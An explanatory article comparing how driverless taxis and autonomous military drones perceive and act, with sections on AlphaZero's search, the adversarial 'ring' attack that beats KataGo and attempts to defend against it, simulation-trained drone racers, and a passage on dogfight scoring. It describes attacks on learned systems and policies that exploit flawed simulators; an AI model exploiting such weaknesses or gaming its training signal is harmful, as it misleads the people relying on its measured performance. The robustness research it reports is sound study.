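# Self-driving cars and military drones: how machines judge situations and choose actions, and how reliably

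## The decisions handed to cars and drones

Driverless taxis and some military drones use software that interprets a scene through sensors and acts without waiting for a person's approval. Both work outdoors among people and vehicles, in surroundings that haven't been arranged for them. The taxis carry paying passengers in more than a dozen American cities, and the drones fly mostly in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Their software goes through similar steps, though the machines themselves have little in common.

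Suppose a driverless taxi approaches a junction where a road crew has put out a temporary stop sign that is not on the taxi's stored map. Waymo, the Alphabet-owned company that leads the American market, describes each sensor's role in a post titled *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Cameras read the sign, lidar (a laser scanner) measures the shape and position of everything nearby, and radar measures how fast other vehicles are moving. The software combines these readings to identify and locate objects, such as the stop sign, a van on the left and a worker by the kerb. It estimates what the van and the worker will do over the next few seconds, then plans the taxi's path, which here means braking to a halt at the line. In Waymo's cars, a separate program checks each proposed path against the laws of physics and the rules of the road, and blocks any path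 that fails.

In November 2025 a Ukrainian operator flying a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft steered through a live video feed, picked out what was probably a Russian tank. Then the radio link failed, as links often do in this war because both armies jam each other's signals. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, reports in Salon that software on board guided the last part of the flight and that the drone hit its target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes the usual method. The software stores an image of the target and locks onto the target, even if it moves. Such a system may predict little more than where the tank will appear in the next few frames of video.

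Both machines repeat a cycle of sensing, recognising, predicting and acting many times a second. Each action changes what the sensors pick up next. When the taxi brakes, the van's driver behaves differently, and when the drone turns, the tank shifts in the picture. A mistake early in the cycle also affects the later steps. If the software takes the stop sign for an advertisement, its prediction and path may be sensible for a junction with no stop sign.

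### Learning from examples

Neural networks do most of the recognising and, in newer cars, much of the predicting and path planning. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers instead of rules written by a programmer. During training, a computer repeatedly gives the network an example, compares the output with the right answer and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. For a car, these examples, called training data, include sensor recordings with the objects labelled and records of how people drove. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company once relied heavily on data from human driving, and its driverless mileage now far exceeds its human-driven mileage.

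A network trained this way works best on scenes that resemble its training examples. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it encounters in use. For example, a network that learned to recognize tanks from pictures of summer fields is less reliable at recognizing a tank under netting in the snow. It will usually still produce an answer, sometimes a confident one, because the basic method has no step that withholds an answer when the input is unfamiliar.

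A related difficulty is the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of odd road event, and each occurs once in a million miles. A car will then meet one about every thousand miles on average. A fleet that drives two million miles a week will meet about 2,000 such events, but only about two of any given kind, so examples of each accumulate slowly. The long tail would exist even if roads never changed, and distribution shift adds to the difficulty whenever a fleet enters a new city or the weather changes.

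Waymo handles very unusual scenes by adding a second, slower network, a vision-language model, which has some general knowledge of the world because it has learned from text as well as pictures. In Waymo's example, a vehicle ahead is on fire but the lane beside it may be physically clear, so a system that looks only for free space might drive through. The vision-language model can signal that this is a fire, which prompts the car to turn round or take another route. Waymo concedes that such models are too slow, and too poor at judging space, to control the car directly.

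The company also says that its routine of collecting awkward cases, retraining and testing again lets it address the long tail systematically. Its record with motorway roadworks in 2026 makes that sound optimistic, because roadworks are common and a problem Waymo had tried to fix came back. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because the software had failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones in April and May. The company made corrections and returned to the freeways, but in November three of its cars drove into an active closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Whether the networks lacked good examples or another part of the software was at fault is not public.

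### How much of the driving the machine does

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Three of the grades matter here.

At Level 2 the car both steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road and step in at once when something goes wrong. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under certain conditions, and the person may stop watching but must take over when asked. *Levels of Automation*, from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, gives the example of a feature for slow, dense motorway traffic that alerts the driver when the traffic clears or the motorway is about to end. At Level 4 nobody needs to be ready to take over. If the system cannot continue, it must bring the car by itself to a minimal risk condition, usually a stop in a safe place.

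SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) reserves the term "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5, where the machine performs the whole driving task. Commercial driverless taxis are Level 4. Level 2 is far more common. About half of the new cars sold worldwide in 2025 had it, according to the International Energy Agency, as reported in Dnews' *Ο παγκόσμιος στόλος Robotaxi έφτασε περίπου τα 8.000 οχήματα* (2026).

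EVKX's *SAE Levels of Driving Automation* points out that an SAE level applies to the feature in use and is not a permanent property of the vehicle. American crash records list Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, both as a driverless taxi and, with a test driver aboard, as a car running a Level 2 system.

Level 3 and 4 systems are meant to work only within a set range of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions, which the standard calls the operational design domain. According to the *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, the system keeps control within the situations its makers designed it for. The operator or a regulator can change the limits. Waymo took its driverless cars off freeways in November 2026, and Tesla keeps its Cybercabs off the road late at night. Any claim that a driverless car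 is safe therefore applies only to a particular domain, and a company can improve its figures by excluding difficult driving conditions.

### When a weapon counts as autonomous

Weapons have no similar scale. Most people cite a definition from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), under which an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can "select and apply force to targets without further human intervention" (Outlook India, 2026). Such a weapon senses things like heat, shape, movement or speed and compares them with a target profile that someone set beforehand. Under this definition, the weapon doesn't have to use artificial intelligence or fly.

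The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 uses almost the same test. It defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes systems that an operator supervises and can override. The directive classes weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected as semi-autonomous. Governments agreed on the basic elements of an international definition in September 2026 but still dispute its wording.

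Under both definitions the question is who selects the target, and that separates three arrangements which news reports often run together.

With remote piloting, a person flies the drone and picks the target, and the attack usually fails if the link to the drone fails. Software may help with navigation or highlight objects on the screen. With terminal guidance, a person picks the target and software steers the drone to it for the last part of the flight. This is what happened to the probable tank in November 2025. With machine selection, a person launches the weapon, perhaps towards a chosen area, and software decides which object to attack. Only weapons with machine selection are autonomous under the ICRC's definition.

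Terminal guidance does not guarantee that the drone hits the target a person picked. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, veered off at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. The drone's software had not been given the choice of target, but it changed what the drone hit by losing its lock on the vehicle.

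Military writers also describe a human as in, on or out of the loop. A person in the loop must approve each action, a person on the loop can only monitor and interrupt, and a person out of the loop can do neither. Outlook India cautions that these are not agreed legal categories, and a single label can mislead because the arrangement may change during one flight. The Ukrainian operator was in the loop when choosing the tank and out of it once the link was lost, so nobody could have called the drone off if a civilian car had pulled up beside the tank in the final seconds.

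### What is in service in December 2026

Waymo has the largest driverless service in the United States, though counts of its territory vary. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) gives 15 metropolitan areas in mid-November. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gives 13 operating areas in the same week, and Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) claimed 14 cities in September. The sources probably draw the boundaries differently. *Robotaxi，光会“开车”还不够* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports a fleet of more than 4,000 cars and over 500,000 paid rides a week. The fleet figure is believable given the size of the June recall.

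Waymo claims its driverless cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. California's Department of Motor Vehicles nevertheless barred them from the state's freeways on 11 November as "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets too, but its service on ordinary streets continues.

Tesla is Waymo's fastest-growing American rival. International Business Times' *10 Things You Must Know About Tesla's Cybercab* (2026) lists Tesla robotaxi services in five Texas cities, three Florida cities and the San Francisco Bay Area, where the cars still carry a safety supervisor. On 10 November the Texas vehicle registry showed 1,302 Tesla robotaxis and 1,297 from Waymo, according to Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026). The article cautions that the registry counts permitted vehicles rather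 than working ones, so the figures are weak evidence of how much driving either company does. Amazon's Zoox is a third competitor.

In China, Baidu's Apollo Go had provided more than 20 million rides by February 2026. Global Times' *Chinese companies make new progress in driverless taxi development* (2026) reports that Pony.ai and WeRide are expanding abroad and that the carmaker Xpeng has begun carrying passengers with nobody in the front seat. The International Energy Agency's estimate of about 8,000 robotaxis worldwide looks low, since Huxiu reports more than 4,000 in China alone.

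The data on drones are much poorer. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither Russia nor Ukraine had yet used AI-equipped drones at scale. It quoted a Ukrainian manufacturer who called the technology "raw" and said the cameras on FPV drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Salon now describes a Ukrainian module that tracks a target and guides the drone over its final 500 metres, and says that Russia fits some of its long-range Geran attack drones with a seeker for the last phase of flight. So terminal guidance has become a regular part of the war, but it is still not the normal way to attack. McAuliffe finds no reliable totals, but reports suggest that such drones are a small percentage of the millions the two armies have used.

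Reports of machines selecting their own targets are few, and the evidence behind them is uneven:

- Russia's V2U, in use since early 2025, is the best documented. Ukrainian specialists who took apart recovered drones found a small Nvidia computer for running AI software, and examples from late 2025 no longer had the communications equipment that an operator would need.
- A Ukrainian radio expert described Russian drones flying in groups of up to six in May 2025, which reportedly chose targets and needed no approval to strike. These may have been V2Us as well.
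- In July 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said that his country had used a drone that picks its own targets in strikes on occupied Crimea. He gave no date for the strikes and said that the drone was not in mass production.
- Ukrainian quadcopters reportedly killed Russian soldiers near Bakhmut about two years ago without a pilot's direction, but other reports say that their makers had preprogrammed them, in which case they may have selected nothing.

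In a Russian strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, people chose the station and software apparently chose the aim point. Together, the reports make it likely that armies have used machines to select targets in combat, but they do not show how often they did so or how well it worked.

### Roads and battlefields

Driverless cars use roads that people designed to be predictable. Lanes, lights and priority rules limit what a vehicle is likely to do next. Most other road users want to avoid a collision, so they brake or steer away when a driverless car makes a mistake. Human drivers also depend on other people's care for much of their safety.

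On a battlefield, the enemy tries to make the machine fail. It paints, covers and moves its vehicles, and it jams radio and satellite signals. Each side also responds to the other's methods. Jamming pushed both armies towards cameras that could track a target without a link, and when that software proved slow to mature, they turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed. Unlike changes to the city junctions where Waymo's cars drive, distribution shift in war can be deliberate, because an army that learns what a drone's software looks for has good reason to change how its forces look.

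The records differ just as much. American operators must report crashes to NHTSA, and outsiders can read the reports. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026), which relays work by the motoring site Electrek, shows that some reports are much more informative than others. The reports on four crashes during driverless operation give speeds and circumstances. In one, a car drove into a flooded pothole at no more than 5 mph. The other four crashes happened with a test driver aboard and a Level 2 system switched on. Tesla withheld the descriptions of these as confidential business information, so outsiders cannot tell who was at fault.

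No regulator collects data on how often attack drones miss. The public learns about their performance from wreckage, videos that one side chose to release, and officials and manufacturers who have something to sell or hide. A drone that flew into an empty field because its software lost the target will seldom appear in these sources.

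## How game-playing programs decide, and the conditions they rely on

Researchers have long used games to test programs that make decisions because, unlike in war, every move is recorded and the rules determine who won. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, won four of its five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Later programs beat professionals at fast video games with hidden information. Whether these wins mean that software is close to judging a road junction or a battlefield well depends on how the programs choose moves and how much the game itself simplifies the choice.

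### How AlphaZero chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. No computer can check every possible continuation, so a program needs a way to choose which ones to examine.

AlphaGo used two kinds of neural network. A policy network proposed promising moves, and a value network estimated who was winning. A policy is the rule that maps what a machine observes to what it does. AlphaGo combined the two networks through tree search, which explores possible continuations of the game. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on games and machine learning, AlphaGo at first learned from databases of games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned through self-play, in which a program improves by playing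 against copies of itself.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Their program, AlphaZero, has a single network with two outputs. For any position, the policy output gives a probability for each possible move, and the value output gives a number from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win).

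Before each move, AlphaZero simulates many continuations (800 during training). Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves through a tree of already examined positions until it reaches a new one. The network evaluates the new position, and the program includes that value in the running average for every move on the path, from the point of view of the player who made that move.

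At each step the search has to pick which move to follow. Silver and colleagues describe the choice in words: it favours moves with a high average value, a high probability and few visits so far. The usual formula, known as PUCT, picks the move with the largest

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value of the positions that simulations have reached through the move, and P is the probability that the policy output gives the move. N is the number of visits to all the moves in the position, and n is the number of visits to this one. The designers set the constant c, and a larger c spreads the search across more moves.

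Suppose there are only two moves, c is 1, and the search has made 64 visits.

| Move | Q | P | n | c · P · √N / (1 + n) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.6 | 49 | 0.6 × 8 / 50 = 0.096 | 0.396 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.4 | 15 | 0.4 × 8 / 16 = 0.200 | 0.450 |

The next simulation follows B. A has the better average, but B's is less certain because the search has visited B much less. Suppose the new position is bad, with a value of −0.55. B's average drops to 0.20 and its sum to 0.390, while A's sum rises slightly to 0.397, so the simulation after that follows A. In a competitive game, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits when the simulations run out.

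The network's estimates contain errors, but Silver and colleagues argue that averaging over many positions tends to cancel them out. Traditional chess programs instead assume the best reply at every step, so the largest single error can affect the final decision. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 chess games against Stockfish, a leading traditional program, while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

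The network starts with random numbers and knows nothing about good play. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game, using the search for every move, and at the end the rules give a result z of +1, 0 or −1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. In the first term, v is the value the network gave to a position. If it gave 0.2 and the player went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training pushes the estimate up. In the second term, p stands for the network's move probabilities and π for the share of visits that each move received in the search. The term shrinks as p approaches π, so the network learns to propose at once what the search found only after 800 simulations. The next search then starts from better proposals. For Go, this cycle took 34 hours and 21 million games, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games.

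### What the game supplies

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge they built into AlphaZero, most importantly "perfect knowledge of the game rules". Board games also help the program in ways that are easy to overlook.

The input to AlphaZero's network is a stack of grids marking exactly where every piece stands, so the program never has to recognise pieces or allow for hidden ones. A driverless car has to work out what is around it from sensor readings, and a parked van may hide a child from every sensor. A drone often has only a small camera, and the enemy uses camouflage and decoys against it.

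Tree search also depends on knowing exactly which position follows each move, which the rules determine in Go. On a road, the result of braking gently is uncertain, because the driver behind may brake too, change lanes or be looking at a phone. A car's planner has to use predictions where AlphaZero uses rules, and the errors build up. If a prediction of the next second were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, all ten predictions in a ten-second plan would be right only about 60% of the time. In war, the enemy also adapts. A car may also have only a fraction of a second to decide, while AlphaZero had a minute for each move in its test matches.

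A Go program chooses among at most 362 moves, one for each point on the board and one for passing. AlphaZero sets the probability of illegal moves to zero and ranks the rest. Steering and speed vary continuously, so engineers who want to search over them must first reduce them to a list of candidate paths. The list may omit the right response. For example, a driver might mount the kerb to let an ambulance through, but a planner that never generates paths over kerbs cannot choose one. A drone's list should include breaking off the attack, but a simple guidance system that only steers towards a locked target lacks that option.

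AlphaZero learns which positions are good entirely from each game's result, z, which is never in dispute. A car trip has no such score. Passengers want to arrive safely, legally, comfortably and soon, and someone has to decide how many minutes of delay a small reduction in risk is worth. Crashes are also too rare to provide much evidence about most individual decisions. A drone strike is even harder to score because its value depends on what the commander intended and who was nearby, whereas a count of hits would also reward destroying the wrong vehicle.

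Finally, losing a game does no damage. One copy of AlphaZero lost each of those 21 million games of Go, and the losses were as useful for training as the wins. A car company cannot let its cars crash millions of times to learn which manoeuvres to avoid. It can use near misses and human driving, but these include few of the worst outcomes. A one-way attack drone destroys itself even when it succeeds, and when it misses, the recording of its last seconds may be lost with it.

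### What StarCraft and Dota changed

Two programs from 2019 did without some of this help. StarCraft II is a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time, and each player sees only the ground near their own units. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned the game by imitating human games and then playing in what DeepMind calls a league, a large collection of programs that keep adapting to one another's strategies. PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is now a full-blown StarCraft 2 Grandmaster* quotes the research paper's main result, a rating above 99.8% of officially ranked human players.

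AlphaStar played without a full view of the game or time to think between moves. Its policy network chose each action directly, without a tree search during play. DeepMind added handicaps so that the program could not win on speed alone. The paper *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes delays in AlphaStar's reactions and a cap on its actions per minute, and a professional player approved these limits.

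DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) claims that the program reached the top league "without any game restrictions". This fairly describes the rules of play, although Boing Boing's *AI plays StarCraft II at "Grandmaster" level* (2019) notes that the matches were one against one. The program still relied on the other conditions. The game software supplied the visible units and their types, so AlphaStar did not have to identify them from an image. The controls were fixed, the game declared a winner, and losing did no harm.

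OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game between two teams of five in which each player controls one character, called a hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chan, Farhi and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team first built a system for one-against-one play, then expanded it to five-against-five and tested it against the professional team OG. OpenAI Five beat OG, then the reigning world champions, in 2019. The program had to cope with hidden information, teammates and games that last most of an hour. But the match used only 17 of the game's more than 100 heroes and left out some items that let one player control several units. Like AlphaStar, the program received the state of the game as data.

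Self-play can therefore work without a full view of the game or turn-taking, and it can handle plans whose benefits come much later. Both programs had a clear score and could fail millions of times without harm, so they provide no evidence about learning when either condition is missing.

### The attack on KataGo

Even with all the advantages of a board game, self-play can leave a program with a serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for one in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns in much the same way as AlphaZero.

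The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of each game. A game-playing program's search normally treats the opponent as a copy of the program itself, but the adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. The researchers could run that network on any position, but they did not use its internal numbers.

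The first adversary exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It got KataGo, which was playing without search, to pass while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a simple rule about when KataGo may pass, and trained the adversary again.

The second adversary exploits a weakness in how KataGo plays the game itself. It gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits a move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. More search reduced KataGo's losses, but at 10 million visits a move, which take over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

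The adversary plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo only because KataGo misevaluates the ring. KataGo typically estimates its own chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and it sometimes detects the danger only one move before the capture.

This is also why people can copy the attack. The adversary had found a plan rather than a long sequence of exact moves to memorise, and carrying it out takes no superhuman calculation because KataGo does little to defend the ring until it is too late. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, learned the plan from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot a head start of nine stones, with which a human professional could expect to beat anyone.

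It is less clear whether weak players could do the same. Wang and colleagues report that other people have since beaten several top Go programs with ring attacks, but the paper's detailed results come from an expert. Someone who copies the plan also still has to steer the game towards a ring.

### Attempts to fix it

To counter the ring attack, KataGo's developers began in December 2022 to start 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions where the attack was already under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

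*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each. KataGo's own defence still performed poorly. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work, a new attacker beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. KataGo's developer added the new attacks to the training positions, but another attacker still won 56% of games at 65,536 visits against the May 2024 network. The researchers also found an unrelated trick that makes KataGo give away two stones for no good reason.

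For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the improved KataGo. The final version could handle all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. A separately trained attacker won 81% at 512 visits with less than 5% of the defender's computing power. But it won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the training had made attacks harder and increased the computing power they required.

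KataGo uses a convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbouring patches. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network learns a local method of judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues tested this explanation with the third defence, a Go program trained with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players but still lost 78% of games to a ring attack.

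They suspect that self-play causes the vulnerability. A program that only meets copies of itself has little reason to explore strategies that neither copy uses, and copies with the same blind spot will not exploit it in each other. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that an ordinary convolutional network trained on a million games between strong human players was also vulnerable, which hints that self-play is not the whole explanation. Large rings of stones are presumably rare in human games too, so the common cause may be a lack of examples.

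Ju and colleagues report a more hopeful result for a network that alternates the two designs. It cut the attack's measured chance of success from 70% to 24%. But they used 24 recorded games by the original attacker, and every defence described here has done well against existing attacks. A test with an attacker trained against the new network would give stronger evidence. The strong networks that the KataGo project released in March and April 2026 also lack such a test. No published attack on them has turned up, which may only mean that nobody has tried.

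### From winning games to judgement

KataGo is still strong at Go. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one in July 2026, but he began each game with a two-stone advantage. Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, puts that advantage at about 18 points and quotes Shin as saying that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game".

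KataGo beats every human professional on equal terms, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary. A single rating of playing strength cannot represent this cycle. Ratings are based on results against the usual range of opponents, and by that measure the adversary should almost never beat KataGo. Similarly, a driverless car's average record over millions of ordinary miles is weak evidence of how it will handle a situation that rarely came up in those miles.

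Programs of this kind usually can't adapt to an opponent between games as Shin did, because a trained network usually stays as it is until somebody retrains it. In the first game of Shin's match, he said, an odd early move by KataGo made a month of his preparation useless, and he lost. He adjusted within days and won the next two. Pelrine could keep using the same trick against the same bot, whereas a human opponent would probably have caught on after a few games.

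Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued that AlphaZero was never the blank slate its makers described, because they gave it the rules and the search procedure. He thinks its success is weak evidence about problems for which nobody can supply either. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues that machine learning suits tasks with regular, repeated patterns and fails when an unfamiliar situation calls for reasoning under uncertainty. Based on their own experiments, Tseng and colleagues expect that if robust play is out of reach in Go, where the rules are clear and programs far exceed people, robustness will be even harder to achieve in more open-ended uses.

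The KataGo results apply less directly to driving than to war. Finding the ring took a determined attacker with free access to a copy of KataGo's network. Most people on the road are trying to avoid a crash, so the more relevant worry for driverless cars is that an equally damaging situation comes up by chance. In war, an enemy army that got a recovered drone's software running could in principle search it for weaknesses as Wang and colleagues did.

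Defenders of the game-playing approach reply that engineers can recreate most of a game's conditions in simulation. A simulator records the exact position of every object and applies fixed rules, and a simulated crash does no damage. Designers can define a score and fill the simulation with rare events. The KataGo case partly supports this argument. Once the developers knew about the ring, they needed to add only a tiny share of extra training positions to stop the original attack. A company that learns of a dangerous road layout can likewise generate thousands of variations on it.

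KataGo had a perfect simulator, since the rules of Go are the same in training and in play, but it was still weak in situations that training never reached. Driving simulators have the same problem, and their simulated pedestrians and drivers may also behave differently from real people. If simulated drivers always give way at a merge, a car trained among them may learn to push in. More training in the same simulator would reinforce the habit, because the simulator scores it as a success. The case for simulation is therefore strongest for tasks that are mostly physics, such as racing a drone through gates, and weaker when the outcome depends on what other people decide to do.

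## Learned skill in physical contests and simulated traffic

Drone racing is mostly a physics problem. Air combat adds an opponent, and city traffic adds dozens of people with their own destinations. Programs trained in simulation have done well at all three, though the main result on traffic comes entirely from simulation.

### Reinforcement learning and the simulation gap

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. After each action, the simulator calculates what happens next and returns a reward, which may be negative. Training tries to maximise the average value of

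r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ is slightly less than 1, so later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99 and there are ten steps a second, a crash ten seconds away counts for about 37% as much as a crash now.

Most of the systems below use a method called proximal policy optimisation, without AlphaZero's tree search. A second network, the critic, predicts the total reward that will follow from each situation. Training makes the policy slightly more likely to choose an action in similar situations if it turned out better than the critic predicted, and slightly less likely if it turned out worse.

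The simulation gap is the loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation acts in the physical world. It arises partly because simulated physics is never exactly right, and a policy will learn behaviour that works only because of the errors. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes early simulated cars that took sharp bends at speeds no real car could manage, until the team limited the tyres' grip. The gap also arises because the exact position of every object is available in a simulator, while a real machine has to estimate positions from noisy sensors.

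Engineers can measure how the real machine differs from the simulated one and correct the simulator, or they can vary the simulated physics at random during training so that the policy cannot depend on any one version. Racing drones trained with each method have beaten human champions.

### Swift against three champions

In drone racing, pilots steer through a series of gates at speeds that can reach 100 km/h or more, using headsets that show the view from their drone's camera. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, built a drone called Swift that races using only its own sensors and computer. Each race was three laps of a 75-metre track with seven square gates.

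A map of the track gave Swift its route, but Swift had to work out its own position. One neural network found the corners of the gates in the camera image. Conventional software combined these with motion estimates from a camera and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. The policy network then received 31 numbers describing the drone's motion, the corners of the next gate and the previous command. It output four numbers, for the total thrust and the rate of rotation about each axis.

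The reward at each step was

progress + view + smoothness − crash

The progress term is proportional to how much closer the drone has come to the next gate. The view term rewards pointing the camera at that gate, because seeing it improves the position estimate. The smoothness term penalizes jerky commands. The drone loses five points if it hits a gate, and the attempt ends. Swift's policy therefore received useful feedback at every step, unlike AlphaZero.

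The first round of training took 50 minutes on one workstation. The policy then flew the drone around the real track three times, for about 50 seconds in total, while a motion-capture system with external cameras recorded the drone's true position. Kaufmann and colleagues compared the recordings with the sensor readings and the simulator's predictions. They added the typical errors to the simulator and trained the policy further.

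Swift, which was trained with this correction, completed the track every time in simulated tests with realistic physics or sensor noise. A policy trained only in the original simulator, a policy trained with random variation, and a conventional controller that followed a precomputed fastest path could not complete a lap. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours Swift because only Swift had real flight data. When they gave the other methods the same data on sensor noise, those methods improved but still did not finish reliably.

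Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and recorded the fastest race, by half a second. If two racers were equally good, a given one would still win at least 15 of 25 races about one time in five, so the result is better evidence that Swift matched the champions than that it surpassed them. The pilots had a week to practise on the track, and their cameras delivered four times as many frames a second as Swift's. But Swift responded in about 40 milliseconds, against an average of 220 for expert pilots, and it had inertial measurements, whereas a pilot on the ground cannot feel the drone's motion.

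Swift lost ten races: four after hitting a gate, four after colliding with its opponent, and only two because it was slower than the human. The policy's input included no information about the opponent. A human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash, but Swift flew for the fastest expected time whatever the state of the race. Kaufmann and colleagues report that Swift had no training in recovering from a crash, and that a change in lighting could make its perception fail.

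### The Abu Dhabi race

Swift's designers had chosen the venue and could install motion-capture cameras there. At an independent competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, the organisers prohibited external tracking and precise measurement of the track. They also supplied the drones, each with a single forward-facing camera and an inertial sensor. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, from Delft University of Technology. The system beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament over two laps of an 11-gate course.

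During training, the Delft team dealt with the simulation gap mainly by randomly varying most of the drone's simulated physical properties, such as drag and motor response, typically by 40% or more. The resulting network is tiny, with three layers of 64 units, and sends commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. The drone flew stably on its fastest lap, even though its measured behaviour sometimes fell outside the 30% range the team used for testing.

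The drone located itself by comparing the gates in its camera image with the gates' known sizes and positions. The system could still work when half the images were corrupted. The team also used the gates to correct the camera's angle after a crash or repair. They flew a lap with a cautious policy, then adjusted the angle until the predicted outlines of the gates matched the images.

The official times make the result look convincing but not flawless. The Delft drone finished in 17.18 seconds in the quarter-final and 16.59 seconds in the semi-final, and no human pilot in the knockout rounds finished in under 19 seconds. Neither side recorded a time in the final, so that heat is weak evidence about speed. At least two other teams' autonomous drones lost to humans without recording a time. The Delft team also had to trade speed for reliability. Its most dependable network took about 23 seconds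 and succeeded in 88% of 43 flights.

Bahnam and colleagues found that their simulator predicted lap times well but crash rates less well, because it did not accurately model errors in estimating position from images. This is a serious limitation for anyone using simulation to show that a machine is safe, since they need accurate crash rates.

The competition included a race between four autonomous drones. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025), a paper from another team, describes this race as a test of collision avoidance. The Delft drone flew more than twice as fast as the slowest drones but came third because it had no way to avoid the others.

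### From simulated dogfights to a real jet

In close-range aerial combat, or dogfighting, a program must account for its opponent. In August 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ended its AlphaDogfight Trials with a match between a program from the company Heron Systems and an F-16 pilot in a virtual reality simulator. DARPA (2020) reports that the program won all five dogfights.

The runner-up in the contest between programs was a team from Lockheed Martin. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, explain the rules. An aircraft did damage by keeping its nose pointed at the other within a cone two degrees wide, at a distance d of between 500 and 3,000 feet. The damage per second was

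(3000 − d) / 2500

so an aircraft 1,000 feet behind its opponent did damage at a rate of 0.8, and one 2,500 feet behind at 0.2. An aircraft lost if its health ran out or if it dropped below 1,000 feet. A fight without a winner after 300 seconds was a draw.

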